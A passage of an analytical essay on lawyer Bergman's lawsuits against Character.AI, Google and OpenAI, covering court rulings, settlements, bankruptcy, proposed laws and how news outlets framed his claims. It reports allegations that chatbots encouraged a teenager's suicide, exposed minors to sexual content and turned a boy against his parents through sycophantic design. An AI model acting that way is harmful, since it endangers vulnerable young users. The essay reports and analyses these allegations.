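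Conway let most of the claims go forward to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. According to Moen, she accepted that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", citing the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and removed Alphabet from the case, but Google remained a defendant. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway inferred Google's knowledge of a defect from allegations about its 2021 decision not to launch the model, and couldn't yet consider evidence of what Google did afterwards.

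Conway let Character Technologies defend itself by relying on the right of its users, under the First Amendment, to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, and the case settled before she returned to it. Bergman told senators that "we successfully overcame a first amendment challenge", which is true only of the motion to dismiss.

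The distinction she drew is a problem for Bergman's more serious charges. Her order doesn't clearly make a company liable for a message encouraging a boy to kill himself, because that looks more like an expression within the app than a defect in it, such as a missing age check.

### The free speech dispute

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. According to the ABA Journal, it compared *Garcia* to a 1980s suit against Ozzy Osbourne by parents who said their son had killed himself after listening to the song "Suicide Solution". Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar point to Bloomberg Government, citing the romantic portrayal of teenage suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. He doesn't think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was unreasonable, or that creators should have to worry about harmful acts by "a tiny fraction of the audience". His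 objection applies to cost-shifting because a company that must pay for harmful words has a reason to suppress harmless ones too.

Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology is more concerned about governments. If chatbot output had no constitutional protection, she said, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. She compared chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011, and stressed that users have a right to receive information. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a well-established tradition of First Amendment law.

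Bergman replied that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. He called it "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that once designers have set some rough parameters, a chatbot is "on its own".

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim on Fox News that chatbots' behaviour is "what they're designed to do." It is harder to blame designers for a particular reply if they have so little control that the output is nobody's speech, but if they have enough control to deserve blame, they start to resemble authors. Bergman can avoid part of the problem by suing over a general choice, such as training a chatbot to keep people talking, rather than any one sentence. He still hasn't answered Branum's point about users, whose right to receive speech doesn't depend on whether a machine has thoughts.

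His other reply is stronger. He told Hepburn that even if the output is speech, people can sue over some kinds of speech, such as defamation and racist abuse at work. He conceded to senators that whether AI output counts as speech is "sometimes yes sometimes no". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, likewise noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A song is the same for every listener, but a chatbot may be responding to a child who has just told it that he wants to die. A court could allow damages for encouraging that child to kill himself and still protect a chatbot's remarks on politics. But the court would have to examine what the chatbot wrote, and Bergman prefers to base his cases on design.

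### The Los Angeles verdict

Bergman's design argument had its biggest success in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at nine. The jury found malice as well as negligence. The court had chosen her case as a bellwether, a test case meant to guide settlement of several thousand others.

Bergman thinks the verdict helps chatbot cases because it was based on the companies' conduct, not on what users had posted. He argues that if a company designs an algorithm to be addictive, it doesn't matter what the algorithm shows. He told senators the content could be "moon beams and rainbows". By the same reasoning, a lawyer could challenge a chatbot's claims to have feelings or its constant flattery without objecting to any opinion it expressed.

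The trial also showed him that discovery can produce useful evidence. He told Children and Screens that the defence blamed K.G.M.'s troubled childhood and her mother. K.G.M.'s lawyers responded with an internal Meta document that, by his account, showed that children with existing mental health problems were more likely to become addicted. Chatbot companies will probably also point to a user's earlier troubles, and a similar document would help the families, though it is not known whether one exists.

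Section 230 should protect a chatbot company less than it protects Meta, because no third party writes the chatbot's messages. But the First Amendment may protect the company more, because it is very hard to explain how a chatbot encouraged a suicide without quoting the chatbot, while a lawyer can describe endless scrolling without quoting any posts. Also, one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts.

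Even in social media, liability may not yet cost companies enough to work as Bergman intends. Kris Perry, who hosted the podcast, said the sums in that month's cases were not large enough to change the companies' behaviour. Bergman answered that the pressure was increasing and that he didn't know where it would end.

### Settlements, bankruptcy and the state suits

The first chatbot cases never reached a jury. The parties in *Garcia* told the court in January 2026 that they had settled in principle, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. According to Moen, a California probate court approved a global settlement with numerous families in July. Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice in October, so she can't bring it again. The terms aren't on the docket, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI and Google paid more than they had gained from the design, the comparison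 at the centre of the brakes example.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. In a court application the next day, the company listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Liability was one cause among several. Bergman declined to comment.

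Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. Character.AI said it would try to sell the business under court supervision by the end of the year and wind the platform down if no sale went through, according to Egypt Independent.

The bankruptcy fits Bergman's view that lawsuits can hurt a company, but it also shows a limit of damages as a deterrent. A company can't pay more than it has, and Character.AI listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. Its founders had returned to Google before the first suit, after making hundreds of millions of dollars from the 2024 deal, according to Futurism. An award against the startup alone would have cost them little. Bergman's firm had also sued the founders and Google, so those claims matter a good deal to whether the next startup will be more careful.

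Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Because a consumer protection case can depend on what a company told its customers, a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. These suits come close to the enforcement Bergman called for in Britain. By 25 October 2026, according to Moen, no court had ruled on any of the state suits or held a chatbot company liable in any of the families' cases. Any deterrence so far comes from settlements, legal costs and the fear of a future verdict.

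### The laws he supports

Bergman objects to self-regulation but supports government regulation. In his 2024 interview with Futurism, he said he wanted the authorities to deal with Character.AI at "the highest levels of regulation in law enforcement". He told Children and Screens that lawsuits and regulation help each other, because lawsuits uncover documents that legislators can use, and regulations give courts a standard for judging a company's care.

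In the United States, Bergman puts the Kids Online Safety Act first. It would impose a duty of care on social media companies and ban certain features, but by his account it does little about chatbots.

He also supports the GUARD Act, which he told Hepburn would apply to chatbots in very limited circumstances and curtail sexual abuse material and content about suicide and mental health. Bloomberg Government described the bill, which senators introduced in October 2025, as a ban on AI companions for minors. Bergman didn't mention the ban, which is much broader than what he described. A third bill, the AI LEAD Act, is closer to his economic argument because it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. He didn't mention that bill when Hepburn asked what the federal government should do.

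Bergman told senators that he wants Congress to restore what he considers the original purpose of Section 230, not repeal it. He would protect companies when they act as publishers of other people's material and leave them with the same duty of reasonable care as any other business. Senator Brian Schatz asked why Congress should write a new statute if Bergman's reading of the existing one was right. Bergman answered that "more kids are going to die" if Congress waited for the courts.

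That urgency also helps explain why Bergman asked Britain, whose government already planned to ban "romantic companion" chatbots, to bar under-16s from all AI chatbots and give families a way to sue in British courts. Under a pure cost-shifting scheme, a company that paid for every injury could decide for itself whether having teenage users was worth the risk. A ban takes that decision away from the company and can prevent injuries that damages could only compensate afterwards.

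## How news coverage carried Bergman's framing

Most people hear Bergman's arguments about chatbots through reporters, who choose which of his sentences to use, whom else to quote and whether to call a claim an allegation. The table compares eight reports published between December 2024 and January 2026. The first two, one from Futurism and Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), cover the same Texas suit. The eight are a selection that leans towards stories about Bergman's own cases. They show how particular reporters handled his claims, but not how typical those reporters were or whether the coverage changed anyone's opinion or any law.

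| Report | Part of the framing | Whose words | Marked as an allegation? | Who replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism, December 2024 | Chatbots tested on children; harm by design | Bergman, the complaint and the reporter | Yes, in the headline and most of the text | Character.AI and Google |
| Axios, December 2024 | Release of an unsafe product | The reporter, summarizing the suit | Yes | Character.AI |
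| Futurism, March 2025 | Untested product; users as test subjects | Garcia, her complaint, researchers and the reporter | Partly; the closing judgment is the reporter's | Neither company answered questions; Google's earlier denial appears |
| Bloomberg Government, 15 October 2025 | Chatbot output is not a person's speech | Bergman | Yes | Two free speech critics |
| Bloomberg Government, 30 October 2025 | A company taking responsibility after lawsuits | Bergman | Not consistently | A trade association lawyer |
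| Fox News, November 2025 | Harm by design | Bergman, after a client | Yes for the client's story; his claim is a direct quotation | Character.AI, near the end |
| Fortune, November 2025 | Design that entangles users | Bergman's written statement | Yes | OpenAI |
| Fortune, January 2026 | Google's refusal to release an earlier chatbot | The reporter, summarizing lawyers | Yes | Google gave no immediate response |

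### One Texas lawsuit, several headlines

Headlines about the Texas suit differed widely in the week Bergman's firm filed it. Futurism put the attribution last, in "Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges". Axios led with Character.AI's new safety features and mentioned the suit second. Gidman (2024), in *Suit*, a summary of Washington Post reporting for the news site Newser, put the attribution first and led with the sexual content that a chatbot allegedly showed a girl for two years. Gidman also repeated Bergman's claim that the companies knew of the danger, quoting the complaint's charge that they exposed children to a technology "they knew to be dangerous and unsafe".

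Futurism opened and closed its report with Bergman's accusation against Character.AI's two founders. Under the headline, it quoted an unnamed speaker who didn't know "how they can sleep at night", and only the last paragraph identifies the speaker as Bergman and "they" as the founders. Bergman evidently wanted to be heard, because at one point he swore in disbelief at the allegations and added, "And you can quote me on that."

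The report does give readers some reasons for caution. It includes replies from both companies, calls many of the legal claims "inventive" and says it is unclear whether Google was really controlling the startup. But the reporter concludes that the platform seems to have repeatedly exposed children to "ghoulish horrors". One of the experts who supports the design argument, Pete Furlong, is from the Center for Humane Technology, which was advising on the lawsuit, as Futurism disclosed.

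Futurism used the same interview in at least two shorter follow-ups. One repeats Bergman's "shell company" charge. The other repeats his remark about sleeping at night, and adds that Meena, the founders' chatbot at Google, was "deemed too dangerous to be released to the public". The main report had said only that Google's leadership considered it too high a risk. The follow-up may have taken "too dangerous" from the Texas complaint, which uses the same words, but it doesn't attribute the phrase, so a lawyer's characterisation reads like background information.

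### How the "experiment" wording spread

Megan Garcia publicly called Character.AI an experiment some weeks before Bergman compared Google to a drug company. When she sued in October 2024, she told the New York Times, "I feel like it's a big experiment", and described her son as "collateral damage", according to The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*. In her complaint, she called the technology "untested".

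The accusation then became more specific. Garcia had described how the events felt to her. The Texas complaint alleged that Google knew the founders meant to experiment on American children. Futurism's December headline went further and said the startup had "tested" chatbots on children. Whether the headline is literally true depends on what counts as a test.

By March 2025, the headline was about Google, the startup's backer, rather than the startup itself. The news aggregator Best of AI listed it as *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* (2025). The question commits the outlet to less than a statement would, but it still associates Google with testing AI on children.

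Futurism didn't quote Bergman in that article. The reporter attributed the term "guinea pigs" to years of criticism of Silicon Valley by lawyers, academics, politicians and parents, and asked whether it fitted Character.AI's young users. Satwik Dutta, a doctoral candidate at the University of Texas at Dallas, said it "was like getting rats for an experiment" and not first asking how it would affect the rats. Dutta builds tools to help diagnose children's speech problems and has to collect and anonymise recordings of minors, which gives him a reasonable basis for criticising how a company handles children's data. But his remark is a judgment about careless deployment, and he offered no measurements of harm.

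Near the end, the reporter answered the question directly, writing that Character.AI's approach felt like trial and error, "Or, in other words, an experiment." The reporter was now using the word in their own voice rather than quoting a parent, a lawyer or a researcher. Much earlier, the article had warned that the details of the accusation "will need to be proven in court", but someone who remembers only the ending would miss that caution.

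The aggregator made a smaller change when it condensed the article. Futurism had written that, according to Garcia and her lawyers, the companies used "the public, minors included, as de facto test subjects". The Best of AI summary describes the companies as "using minors as de facto test subjects". Omitting the adults makes it sound as if the companies had picked out children for testing.

Parents also helped spread the idea. Doe, the parent who told senators that children were not experiments, said the country had added seatbelts to cars "without stopping innovation", a comparison close to Bergman's argument about brakes. Futurism repeated Garcia's October 2024 quotation in its story on the January 2026 settlements, according to Briefly's *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*.

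Bergman helped spread the words "guinea pigs" and "experiment", but there is no good reason to credit him with inventing this wording. "Guinea pigs" was already a common criticism of technology companies, and a parent whose child has died could have thought of "experiment" without a lawyer's help. His influence is easier to see in the court papers, which his firm filed with its co-counsel. When a reporter quotes his firm's complaint and then quotes Bergman agreeing with it, both quotes give the same side's account.

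Journalists can also print a harsh accusation from a complaint with less legal risk than the same words from an interview, because American libel law generally protects a fair and accurate report of a court filing. Lawyers know this, and some passages seem written for reporters. In September 2025 Bloomberg Government devoted the second paragraph of a story to a complaint's claim that Character.AI's programmers "slapped a safe for kids rating" on an abusive product and "walked away a billion dollars richer". The reporter accurately credited the sentence to the complaint, but readers would be more likely to remember the billion dollars than the source.

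### Television, legal news and wire copy

Bergman appeared on *Fox & Friends* with his client Mandi Furniss in November 2025. Fox News's written account begins with Furniss, who said a chatbot had turned her autistic son against his parents "almost like an abuser would". It then quotes the messages about children who kill their parents. Bergman is quoted only after that, saying he wishes the case were an "aberration" and blaming the chatbot's "sycophantic" and "anthropomorphic" design.

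By that point the audience has a frightening story in mind, so his claim that chatbots are designed to do this sounds like the explanation. He then moves from Furniss's son, who got help in time, to parents who are "burying their children". He gives no figures, and nobody in the article asks how he knows that the design caused the boy's behaviour. Near the end, Character.AI expresses sympathy, describes its ban on minors and says it can't discuss pending litigation in detail, which leaves the family's version largely unanswered.

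ABC told the same family's story in a different order that week. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) begins with the ban and a statement from Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who called it a "bold step forward". It then presents Furniss, whose account is just as serious here, as a mother for whom the policy came too late.

Legal reporters quoted people who disagreed with Bergman. In its article of 15 October 2025, Bloomberg Government quoted Becca Branum on the danger of leaving chatbot output unprotected, followed by Bergman, who rejected the idea. Eugene Volokh then defended literature about suicide, and Bergman responded that a child's supposed right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" was "repugnant" to the First Amendment. The article ended by quoting Mary Anne Franks, whose view is closer to Bergman's.

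This format tests his reasoning better, because readers can see which objections he answers and which he avoids. It is also less moving, since the article mentions Sewell Setzer only as an unnamed 14-year-old Florida boy and quotes no parent. Because the article is about speech, it barely covers whether companies tested chatbots on children. Someone who read only this article would think of Bergman mainly as one side in a constitutional argument, while a *Fox & Friends* viewer would think of him as the lawyer beside a distressed mother.

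Bergman's tone in news coverage also depended on the occasion for the story. After Character.AI announced its ban on minors, he sounded conciliatory in Bloomberg Government, saying companies still had to answer for what they had done, "but hopefully there won't be any more cases in the future". His co-counsel, Meetali Jain, was harsher in the same article, accusing the industry of launching products that "break minds" and then making minimal changes. A week later, Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI. These don't contradict his statement, since they concerned another company and earlier events, but readers would have had little reason to expect them from the quotation.

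News agency coverage gave Bergman less chance to explain himself. The Associated Press report on the seven suits quoted his prepared statement that OpenAI had designed its product "to blur the line between tool and companion". Fortune and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* carried the same passage, including a quotation that spells the plaintiff Alan Brooks's first name "Allan". Newsday also ran the text. All three outlets published the same report, which was based partly on one press statement.

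That report, as printed in Newsday, was fairly careful in saying that the lawsuits "claim" OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. The attribution matters because an internal warning would be strong evidence if the plaintiffs could produce it in court. OpenAI responded by calling the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and saying it was reviewing the filings, without confirming or denying that such warnings existed.

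Profiles focused on other lawyers. WIRED focused on Laura Marquez-Garrett, Bergman's colleague. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's July 2026 article focused on Jain, opening with Sewell's death and then a phone call Jain received several months later. It also reported that hundreds of people who had contacted her blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency. Like Bergman's clients, these people sought out a lawyer, so they are not a representative sample of chatbot users.

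Other people also make much of Bergman's argument in the press. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) attributed the view that companies shouldn't police themselves to "lawyers and civil society groups" and quoted Jain, who called "unleashing chatbots on minors" inherently dangerous. Bergman had used the verb "unleash" about Character.AI's founders nine months earlier. The company's reply was more substantial than the one on Fox, saying that its characters were for entertainment and that every chat carried a prominent reminder that they weren't real people.

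### What "allegedly" applies to

The summary of CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) attaches "claimed" to the wrong fact. It describes lawsuits by families who "claimed their teenage children died by suicide" or hurt themselves after using the app. Read literally, this casts doubt on whether the children died, when the dispute is over whether the chatbots contributed.

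In its article on the ban, Bloomberg Government described teenagers who had mental health crises or died by suicide "after becoming emotionally attached to chatbots", and did not add "allegedly". "After" indicates only timing, but many readers will take it to mean that the attachment caused the harm.

Fortune was more precise in January 2026 when it wrote of technology that "allegedly contributed" to a death. But in the same passage, it said lawyers "claim" that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, although the Wall Street Journal had independently reported the refusal. Readers could think the refusal is as uncertain as the cause of the death, when it is among the better-supported parts of Bergman's case.
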